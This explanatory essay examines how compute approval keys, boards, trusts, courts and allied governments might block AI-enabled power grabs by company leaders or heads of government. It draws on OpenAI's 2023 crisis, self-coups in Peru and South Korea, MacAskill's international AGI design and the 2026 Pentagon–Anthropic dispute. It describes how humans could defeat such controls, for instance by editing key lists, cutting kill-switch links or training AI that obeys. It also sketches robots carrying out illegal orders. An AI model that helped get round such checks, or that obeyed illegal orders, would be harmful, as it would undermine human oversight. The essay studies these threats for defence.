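The best-known attempt by insiders to stop the head of an AI company took place at OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. Investors had no vote. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the other four directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). By Monday, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, was offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed,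 including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman on Friday.

On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The firm found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it.

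So the directors had the legal power they needed, but they still lost because holding to their decision would have meant losing nearly all the company's staff. A compute key would have helped a little by letting them keep OpenAI's chips idle, but Microsoft owned the data centers and was ready to hire the staff.

But the board was not resisting a coup. It gave the employees very little explanation, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. They might have acted differently if the directors had shown them evidence that Altman was about to break the law to seize power. The case is therefore weak evidence of how staff would respond to an open power grab. It is better evidence that a board can't enforce its authority over a popular chief executive when the staff and the main investor side with him.

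The employees turned out to be the strongest blocking set in the company, because it couldn't operate without them. They used that power to restore the chief executive, but another workforce could use it to oppose one. The leadership could remove this check by replacing staff with AI, without changing who holds the keys.

### Boards and Anthropic's trust

An independent board is the usual remedy for a chief executive with too much power. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company under an agreement with California's attorney general. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics. One of the other two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding another director who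 is not on the company's board. Because the two boards overlap so much, they would count as roughly one keyholder.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent group meant to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. The trust picks four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the trustees in late October as Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose their own successors, so Anthropic's executives cannot simply appoint friendlier ones.

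Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote, enough to choose the other three directors if most of the founders agree. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put growing pressure on the structure.

The trust's majority on the board is fragile. In October one of its four seats was vacant, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three who were not, and at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The offering may have changed the tie rule, but a trust that is slow to fill a seat can still lose its majority. The trust also does not fully control one of the four seats. If it chooses a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, a board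 committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. If the company's leadership had replaced most of its staff with AI, few employees would be left to vote, and the leadership would have chosen them.

loops also points out that the trust's governing agreement is not public, and presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If the founders' votes count towards that majority, they could supply much of it.

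The trustees' main defense against a power grab would be slow. They would have to elect directors, the directors would have to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff would have to accept the dismissal. OpenAI's board failed at that last step. Even if the trust can veto a decision directly, Anthropic's chips can run without the trustees' agreement. A compute key would let the trustees refuse a run without relying on anyone else, and they would be better keyholders than Anthropic's officers because the chief executive cannot dismiss them. But they would still need a way to learn what a run was for without depending on the executives.

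### Employees and whistleblowers

A company could let its employees elect some keyholders for fixed terms, during which managers could not dismiss them. The employees would know the work and would often hear early about anything strange. But in November 2023 about nine in ten OpenAI employees backed Altman, so keyholders elected that week would probably have signed whatever he asked. Staff do not always defer to management. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much easier than being the one person whose refusal stops a run worth millions.

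Shares make refusal harder still, but elected holders could give theirs up or receive a fixed payment instead.

Whistleblower protection deals with the fear of dismissal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes measures for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Technical staff could raise safety concerns anonymously, through a surrogate, in a channel that has to resolve them. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring a "substantial and specific danger". Congress would also give an expert board binding authority over decisions such as training new models.

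A private company could copy most of this, but its leadership could withdraw whatever the law did not require. Even under a good law, a court might take a year to reinstate a dismissed keyholder, and by then the replacement would already have signed. The protection would be stronger if the dismissed holder's key stayed valid, and the successor's did not work, until someone outside the company had reviewed the dismissal.

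### Approval software that outsiders control

That last rule works only if the company can't edit the list of valid keys. The company's officers could keep the keys while an outside body controlled the software that checks them. The chips would accept only updates signed by that body, and would send it proof of which version they were running. Forethought similarly argues that a leader trying to seize power could remove many safeguards but could not unilaterally remove technically enforced terms of service.

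Outside control of the software would block the second step of the leadership's route. It would block the third step only if the outsider also decided which jobs needed approval, which would require looking inside the company's work. It would not affect the first step unless the outsider also reviewed appointments. An outsider with all these powers would be doing much of a keyholder's job. The outsider could also change the rule alone to shut the company down or let a favored person in, so the power to sign updates would also need to be divided among several parties.

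The AI that replaces staff could also be a check. Forethought recommends that companies train research systems to refuse requests to get around security or insert a secret loyalty. These systems could still refuse after every human who would have objected had left. But the company's leaders direct the training, so they could train a version that doesn't refuse, unless that training run needed approval from someone they couldn't replace.

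### Resigning instead of refusing

Employees who think their company is behaving dangerously have mostly responded by leaving. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

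Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Less than a month later, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches there (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

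Coxon and Robinson had a large audience but no power to stop anything. The week Robinson's essay appeared, however, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. An internal check can evidently stop a launch when the leadership accepts the result. Robinson's reports may have improved such checks over the years, but he could no longer work on them after he resigned.

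A keyholder who resigns in protest can make it easier for a run to go ahead. Suppose a company has five holders and needs three approvals for a run. Two holders would sign for the chief executive and three would refuse, so the run cannot start. If one of the three resigns and the chief executive appoints someone willing to sign, the run will have its three approvals. A holder who objects to a run should usually stay and refuse to sign until the company fires them, then contest the dismissal.

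Earlier departures suggest that the company might also abolish the job. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, resigned in 2024, the company also disbanded the readiness team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. If that team had held a compute key, OpenAI's leadership would have decided who got it next. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, had left a few months earlier, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported. If people who object to their company's conduct are the most likely to leave, those who remain will tend to be more willing to sign.

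### Delay, witnesses and conspirators

Internal keys still have some value against the leadership. A chief executive who has to replace two holders, change the software and relabel a run needs time and helpers, and any helper might talk. If each helper has an independent 10 percent chance of alerting someone outside, the chance of exposure is 19 percent with two helpers and 65 percent with ten. The real figures are unknown and probably lower, since a leader would choose discreet people.

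Firing a keyholder would also be a warning. News outlets reported OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers within days, even though the researchers had no formal power. If the public knew who held a company's compute keys, journalists and regulators would notice when two keyholders left in the same month.

Companies could make this warning more useful by slowing replacements. For example, the chips could reject a new holder's key for the first 60 days, with outsiders controlling the software so that the company couldn't shorten the wait. The remaining holders could approve ordinary work in the meantime, as long as there were enough of them. A leader who wanted to replace holders with loyalists would have to do it two months before the new keys worked, and the dismissed holders would be free to talk during that time.

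Internal keys offer less protection as AI takes over employees' work. A leader who needs ten helpers today might later need two, and AI systems trained to obey would not go to a journalist. Internal keys are therefore most useful while the company still depends on its staff, which is also when employees have the most bargaining power to demand that someone outside, such as a regulator or the trustees, hold some of the keys too.

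## Keyholders who could outlast a self-coup by the head of government

A regulator with a compute key can refuse a company's chief executive, but most regulators answer to a head of government. In a self-coup, the head of government is the attacker, who already commands the police and can declare an emergency. The evidence on who could still refuse comes from political scientists' counts of self-coups and from three attempts, two in Peru and one in South Korea. None of the three attempts involved AI, so they apply to compute keys only by analogy.

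### How often self-coups succeed

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a self-coup as a chief executive's sudden and illegal effort to keep, consolidate or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, explain in Asia Times that they leave out Bolivian president Evo Morales's move to get around term limits in 2017 because the courts approved it.

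Researchers disagree about how many self-coups there have been. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that did not fully meet its criteria. Chin and Wright count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find only 31 self-coups under any kind of government. In dictatorships 18 of 21 succeeded, but in presidential democracies only two of seven did.

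The two success rates for democracies probably differ because the teams count different things. Chin and Wright include election interference and attacks on opposition parties, while the other team has so few cases that reclassifying one would move its rate by 14 percentage points. Chin and Wright's larger count is the better guide, but it doesn't mean that any elected leader who tried would probably win, because leaders tend to try when they expect to succeed.

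Both teams agree that self-coups usually fail because the armed forces refuse to help. Among the democracies that Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare, every leader who shut down another branch of government had the military's support, and every leader who tried and failed lacked it, except in El Salvador. Compute keyholders might keep a leader from getting AI that could replace soldiers, though they couldn't command the soldiers themselves.

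### Lima, April 1992

On the night of Sunday 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Troops occupied their buildings at the same time. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) says the government put the heads of both chambers of Congress under house arrest and sent soldiers to newspapers and broadcasters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's President Suspends Constitution and Congress* reported that the military chiefs declared "their most decided support". Legislators and judges had no time to use their formal powers.

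The legal changes took only days longer. On Monday Fujimori announced that he would remove judges. On Tuesday the attorney general announced his resignation, and the government dismissed him the same day. By Thursday it had removed 13 Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional court. A decree on 23 April removed another 130 judges and prosecutors and barred the judges from challenging their dismissal in court. The wife of former president Alan García tried twice to file a petition on his behalf, and security forces stopped her.

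Foreign governments moved more slowly. Foreign ministers of the Organization of American States first met on 13 April, eight days after the coup, and appealed for the return of democratic institutions. On 18 May, six weeks after the coup, Fujimori promised them an elected assembly that would amend the constitution. The ministers then recommended that the organization help with this election if Peru asked, although leaders of Peru's main parties opposed this.

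### Lima in 2022 and Seoul in 2024

Thirty years later another Peruvian president tried the same thing and lost office within hours. On 7 December 2022, with Congress due to vote on removing him, Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. Ministers, diplomats and the head of the army resigned, according to AS/COA's *Primer* (2022). La Voz's *Pedro Castillo fue destituido y Dina Boluarte ya es presidenta* reported that the top courts objected and that the armed forces and police said they would not support him. The head of Congress called a session that members could attend in person or online.

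Congress's record of the session, *Temas tratados en la 25.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (Congreso de la República del Perú, 2022), shows that it opened at 12:32 and that by 13:51 Congress had removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Members reconvened at 15:49 to swear in his vice-president and finished at 16:10, and no troops had tried to keep them out.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law shortly before 22:30 on 3 December 2024. His decree banned the National Assembly's activities, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, asked citizens in a live broadcast to come to the Assembly. Special forces had orders to occupy the building and arrest politicians, but staff fought them inside while crowds gathered outside, Links'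 *South Korea* reports. At 01:02, 153 minutes after the declaration by Links' count, 190 members voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law.

South Korea's constitution requires a majority of all 300 members, or 151, for this demand, so the soldiers could have prevented it by keeping out 40 of the members who voted for it. The vote didn't end martial law by itself, because parliament can demand that the president cancel it but has no veto, as OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) explains. Yoon announced the cancellation at about 04:30, three and a half hours after the vote. Until then, the result depended on whether soldiers would keep enforcing an order that parliament had rejected. The soldiers had already been reluctant, partly because of what the army had done to civilians in May 1980. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes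 that the country's democracy "barely survived".

### What a keyholder needs to survive

Fujimori's decrees show why a keyholder needs a post that the executive cannot fill. He cleared out the two highest courts in four days. When Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to set aside the election results in January 2021, he could not dismiss Pence, because Pence was an elected official. Pence refused, and Congress certified the result. Chin and Wright count the episode as an attempted self-coup, as do Pion-Berlin and colleagues.

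The key must also be out of reach of the police and emergency law. If legislators could approve a run only from terminals in the parliament building, whoever held the building would control the terminals. In 2022, Peru's Congress let members take part remotely, and a signing device can also work from anywhere. But the police and decrees can still reach members in the country, and even a keyholder abroad may have relatives whom the leader can threaten.

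Keyholders must find out that a coup is happening. Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon all announced theirs, because they needed people to obey new orders. A leader who relied on AI could stay quiet for longer, and might request an ordinary-looking training run weeks before moving against parliament. A keyholder abroad would therefore need sources other than the government. For instance, officers of the legislature and the courts could each send a signed message every day, and include an agreed phrase if someone was forcing them to write. If the messages stopped or the phrase appeared, the keyholder would stop approving runs until someone had spoken to the officers in person.

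The last requirement is that compute stops unless the keyholders approve its use. Korean legislators had to gather 151 votes to oppose martial law, so soldiers at the door helped Yoon. If martial law had lapsed at midnight unless the Assembly approved it, Yoon would have needed the soldiers to bring members in and make them vote his way. The same rule would have made the eight-day delay in 1992 harmless, because compute that needs fresh approvals stays off while foreign ministers arrange a meeting, at least once any existing operating licence has expired.

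These four conditions only make it possible to refuse. Keyholders who like the leader or expect the leader to win may sign willingly.

### Who could still refuse after a sudden coup

Voters choose legislators, which satisfies the first condition, but more than half of self-coup attempts in democracies target the legislature or the judiciary, according to Chin and Wright. Giving each legislator a share of the key would help. Suppose 151 of South Korea's 300 legislators had to sign a compute request. Yoon's party held 108 seats, so he would have needed at least 43 signatures from outside it, and he couldn't have got them by locking the building. Party loyalty would still have helped him a good deal, since only 18 of the 108 took part in the vote against martial law. Days later, most of the party boycotted the first vote to impeach him, which failed as a result, according to *South Korea shook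 a presidential power grab* (Lee and Yang, 2024).

Courts can recognize an open breach quickly, as Peru's did in 2022. They are weaker keyholders if the keys belong to the office, because a leader who replaces judges, as Fujimori did with 21 of them in four days, also puts their keys in the hands of his appointees. Personal keys would have prevented this, at least until someone issued new ones to the judges' successors.

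Opposition parties have an advantage as keyholders because the head of government doesn't choose who runs them and they lose badly if the coup succeeds. But their leaders are the first people the head of government arrests. A party could keep its signing device with a trusted member abroad, who would stop signing if the party's leaders disappeared. An opposition party also has reasons to obstruct the government even when there is no coup, so it would be safer to make it one of several possible signatories than to require its approval for every run.

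Ordinary citizens might have made poor keyholders in Lima, although crowds of them helped in Seoul. A poll in Lima within 48 hours of Fujimori's coup found that 71 percent approved of dissolving Congress and 89 percent approved of restructuring the judiciary, according to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022). If 101 people drawn from that public had voted independently on his request, each with a 71 percent chance of approving it, the request would have passed a two-thirds rule about four times in five. Some of those polled may have been afraid to answer truthfully, but fear might also have led panel members to sign.

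Allied governments come closest to meeting all four conditions. The leader can't appoint their officials or arrest their ministers, and they can learn what is happening through their embassies and intelligence services. It is less certain that they would refuse. When President Park Chung-hee declared martial law in South Korea in 1972, the United States made no substantive protest, according to Korea Pro. President Nixon later told Park's prime minister that he would not lecture the country on its "internal affairs".

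International staff have the same protection from dismissal and arrest if they work outside the country. But their member states can give them instructions, and the Organization of American States was willing to work with Fujimori once he offered an election. A one-night refusal is therefore much easier to count on than a six-week one. One night may be enough against a leader who needs the compute immediately, but a leader who already holds the capital can wait longer than that.

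### When the leader takes years

Self-coups are less common than gradual takeovers. *Incumbent takeovers* counts both sudden and gradual expansions of power, and finds 495 by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. In a gradual takeover, the leader uses a loyal majority to pass new laws, or calls a referendum on a new constitution. Every step may be legal, and none gives a keyholder an obvious moment to refuse. Lee, in *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, notes that this gradual erosion is hard to detect.

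El Salvador is an example of both a fast and a slow self-coup. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He backed down a few days later, after the Supreme Court ruled against him. In May 2021, once his party had won a majority, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber. If that chamber had held a compute key, the key would have stayed out of Bukele's control in 2020 but passed to his allies when the legislature replaced the judges in 2021.

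A rule for what happens when keyholders fall silent offers no protection here, because the keyholders keep signing while the leader appoints more of them over time. Suppose nine judges serve staggered nine-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year. A leader who fills every vacancy controls a majority after five years. Requiring seven of the nine to sign would extend this to seven years. In many countries that is longer than one presidential term, so voters would get at least one chance to remove the leader, if elections are still fair.

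A law that gives a key to an opposition party has to define that party carefully. If the key belongs to "the largest party outside the government", a leader can sponsor a loyal party to fill that role. A leader can also weaken a real opposition party through prosecutions. Before December 2024, Yoon's government had brought many thinly supported charges against Lee and raided the offices and homes of liberal politicians, according to the Quincy Institute. People still thought it outlandish that Yoon might impose martial law. A keyholder who had stopped signing that autumn would have seemed partisan, even though the decision would have seemed wise by January.

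Allies hold out better than domestic institutions because the leader cannot appoint their ministers, however long the process takes. But allies can get used to the changes. One remedy is to agree in advance on events that would trigger a stricter rule. For example, if a government postponed a national election or dismissed judges outside the normal procedure, every new run could require a second foreign signature. A government is more likely to accept such a rule before it has done anything to trigger it. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the related suggestion that a centralized AI project write response plans for crises, including internal power grabs.

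### MacAskill's nine founders

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a design in which allies hold most of the keys. The design is for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. He presents the design as tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

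The project would have nine founding members: the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Half the project's compute would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centers. MacAskill includes the split weights and the kill switches to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists.

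Decryption requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it by refusing. An American president who carried out a self-coup would hold one share and need five more. The other Five Eyes countries could supply only four, so the president would also need one from a chip-supply country. The four chip-supply countries can therefore stop decryption by themselves if none of them gives in. Six founders can also decrypt the weights without the United States, and they would have somewhere to run the model because half the compute is outside American territory.

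Voting power in the project, by contrast, follows ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent together, and countries that kept to the rules 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, and companies could buy it but not vote with it. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to make major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty.

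MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, along with the split weights and the kill switches. These safeguards matter a great deal because an American leader might be able to rewrite the treaty lawfully, and a vote could do so quickly, but would not supply five missing shares of a decryption key.

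Split weights protect a model only while it is encrypted, and the chips have to decrypt it to run it. If the model serves customers around the clock, some machines always hold a decrypted copy. A president who sent troops into an American data center could keep those machines running without further signatures, and might be able to copy the weights from them. The four blocking countries could still block the next model, but they could not stop the president from using this one.

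MacAskill says that the leaders of all founding members would have access to the kill switches, but it is unclear whether one member could trigger a switch alone, which matters a lot. The table assumes that in a real American self-coup each of the other eight founders has a 50 percent chance of deciding to stop the compute, and that in an ordinary year each of the nine has a 2 percent chance of trying to stop it by mistake or out of malice. Both figures are arbitrary, and the table also assumes that the members decide independently.

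| Members needed to trigger the switch | Chance it stops the compute in a real coup | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.6% | 17% |
| Two | 96% | 1.3% |
| Four | 64% | 0.002% |
| Six | 14% | Almost zero |

Requiring two members to agree on a stop prevents most wrongful stops and reduces protection only slightly. But the eight would influence one another, and all of them depend on the United States for their defense, so the chances of stopping a coup are probably lower than those in the table. South Korea is also one of the founders. If the project had existed on 3 December 2024 and one member had been enough to stop it, Yoon could have shut down all its compute that night.

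A kill switch works by sending a command to stop, so troops who controlled an American data center could defeat it by cutting the connection, unless the machines shut down automatically when signals from the keyholders stopped.

The United States might not accept the switches. MacAskill offers a milder variant in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Other countries could then destroy their chips to keep them from an American coup leader, but the leader would still have the American share, which might be enough to run a finished model.

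### Lawful governments and real emergencies

Allies who hold keys to stop a coup could also use them against a government that has done nothing wrong. If voters elected a president whose foreign policy the allies disliked, four of them could withhold the next model. They might also withhold it to win something for themselves. An elected government would have good reason to call this interference, and telling its supporters that the key exists to protect democracy would not reassure them.

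MacAskill's answer is to keep the foreign role small. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over relatively few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This reduces foreign interference but doesn't remove the objection, because those few decisions include the most important ones. Designers could reduce interference further by accepting a signature from the domestic opposition in place of the foreign one. A government with broad support at home would then never need a foreign signature. But this would also give a coup leader another way to get the missing signature, by imprisoning the opposition's leader and forcing them to sign.

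On balance, the objection justifies limiting what foreign keyholders can block, but not leaving them out. Park and Fujimori also wanted other countries to stay out of their affairs, and a rule against all interference protects whoever controls the capital city. Refusing to sign is also a mild form of interference, because it denies a government new AI from a project it chose to join but leaves its courts, army and budget alone.

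Keyholders would still have to tell a coup from a real emergency. Leaders who seize power usually name a threat, and sometimes the threat is real. Few people believed Yoon's claims about "anti-state forces", but Peru was fighting a brutal insurgency in 1992 when Fujimori said that terrorism, drug trafficking and corruption left no time for ordinary reform. Keyholders also can't rely on an emergency declaration to identify a self-coup, since only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involve one.

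Keyholders can check whether the leader has followed the legal procedure more easily than they can check whether the threat is real. Peru's constitution set out how a president could dissolve the lower house and forbade dissolving the Senate, so Fujimori broke it on the first night, whatever the danger from terrorists. South Korean law allowed Yoon to declare martial law, but it also let parliament demand that he end it, and he sent soldiers to parliament. Keyholders could agree beforehand to keep signing in an emergency as long as the legislature can meet and the judges are still in their posts.

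This test fails when the procedure is in dispute. In about 40 percent of self-coup attempts in democracies, the leader tries to undermine an election or keep the winner out of office. If two people claim to have won, keyholders abroad take a side by deciding whose requests to consider. Even the events of December 2022 can be interpreted in more than one way. A Peruvian court sentenced Castillo to more than 11 years in prison in November 2025, and his appeal was still pending a year later, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). Crónica Viva's *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema* (2026) reports his claim that a United Nations working group called his detention arbitrary and asked for his immediate release. His detention and his attempt to close Congress are separate legal questions, but a keyholder who wanted to sign for one side or the other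 could use either as an excuse.

A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken approval. A government refused during a real emergency loses some weeks of new training and can ask again with better evidence, whereas keyholders who approve a request during a coup may never again be free to refuse one. The comparison changes in a war, when an enemy could use those weeks and parliament may be unable to meet for reasons unrelated to a coup. Keyholders could then let existing defensive systems keep running while withholding approval for new models, but this would give a leader planning a self-coup a reason to get as much as possible classified as defense beforehand.

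## When the company and its host government act together

A chief executive can dismiss a reluctant keyholder but can't arrest one, while a president can order an arrest but may have nobody on hand who could rewrite the software that checks approvals. Many safeguards against one of them rely on something that person lacks, which the other can supply when the two work together.

The company brings chips, data centers, engineers and a finished model, while the government brings police, secrecy laws and the power to change the rules. In the seven-holder example, they start with three keys (L1, L2 and G) and are well placed to bypass the other domestic holders. If a court officer refuses to sign, the government can declare the refusal illegal, and the company's engineers can install an update that removes the court's key from the list the chips accept. If an engineer objects, the company can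 fire the engineer and the government can classify the project, which makes talking about it a crime. An outside body that controls the approval software is little help if it is in the same country, because officials can order it to hand over its signing key and keep quiet about it.

No company and government are known to have used frontier AI to seize power together. The best evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over limits on the use of AI, and when Anthropic and the White House both tried to decide who could use a powerful new model. The remaining safeguards have been tested mostly by reasoning from proposed designs.

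### How two vetoes become one

One simple rule would require signatures from both the company and the government for every large run. The government could then block a rogue executive, and the company could block a rogue president, but the rule would not stop a power grab if neither objects.

Suppose the company and its host government each have a 10 percent chance, over some period, of going along with an abuse of the compute. If they decide independently, both go along 1 percent of the time. But the same events influence both. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis in which each has a 40 percent chance of going along, and that otherwise each has a 2.5 percent chance. Each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but now both go along more than 3 percent of the time. These figures are arbitrary, and they leave out the possibility that one side pays, persuades or threatens the other.

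A contract can bring a company and its host government together without any threat. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include a right to "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that agrees to this leaves it largely to the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, and so gives up its main ground for refusing, perhaps years before anyone plans a coup.

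Nationalisation goes further, because the government then employs the people who were supposed to check it. A milder American tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defense needs.

Fear of a rival country can lead a company and its government to act together without threats or payments. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tensions with another power lead military officials to buy robots to replace soldiers, under great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, even if everyone involved believed they were defending the country.

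A leader of the company or the government may also have a stake in the other. A president's family could own shares in the company, or the company's chief executive could expect a cabinet post. Disclosure rules would reveal the shares but not a private promise of a post.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

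On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to give in. He said the department had other suppliers, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

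Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within days, agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were cutting off access.

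The government could punish Anthropic severely, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the government didn't get Anthropic's agreement. Hegseth carried out his threat to exclude the company but not his threat to compel it.

Anthropic had even less control over how the department used the models it already had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not view the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and in practice the company could withhold only its next model.

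The official memorandum behind the designation had argued the opposite, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The government backed away from that argument in court once it was clear that the company didn't have the access to do so. A compute key would have given Anthropic part of the power that the memorandum wrongly said it had.

The department objected even to something much weaker. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, such a call was the closest thing in the dispute to asking a keyholder for a signature, and Michael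 considered it a reason to exclude the company.

In early October, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed a BBC report that the department had stopped using Claude. Officials had meant to finish removing it by the end of August but overran because so many systems contained it. A supplier whose product is built into many systems therefore has some informal power to delay, even with no technical means of refusing. The delay here was about seven months from the president's order, but it affected a customer that wanted to leave. It would not slow a government that wanted to keep using a model it already had.

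### How the dispute stands

The courts have split. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its own AI supplier.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according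 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

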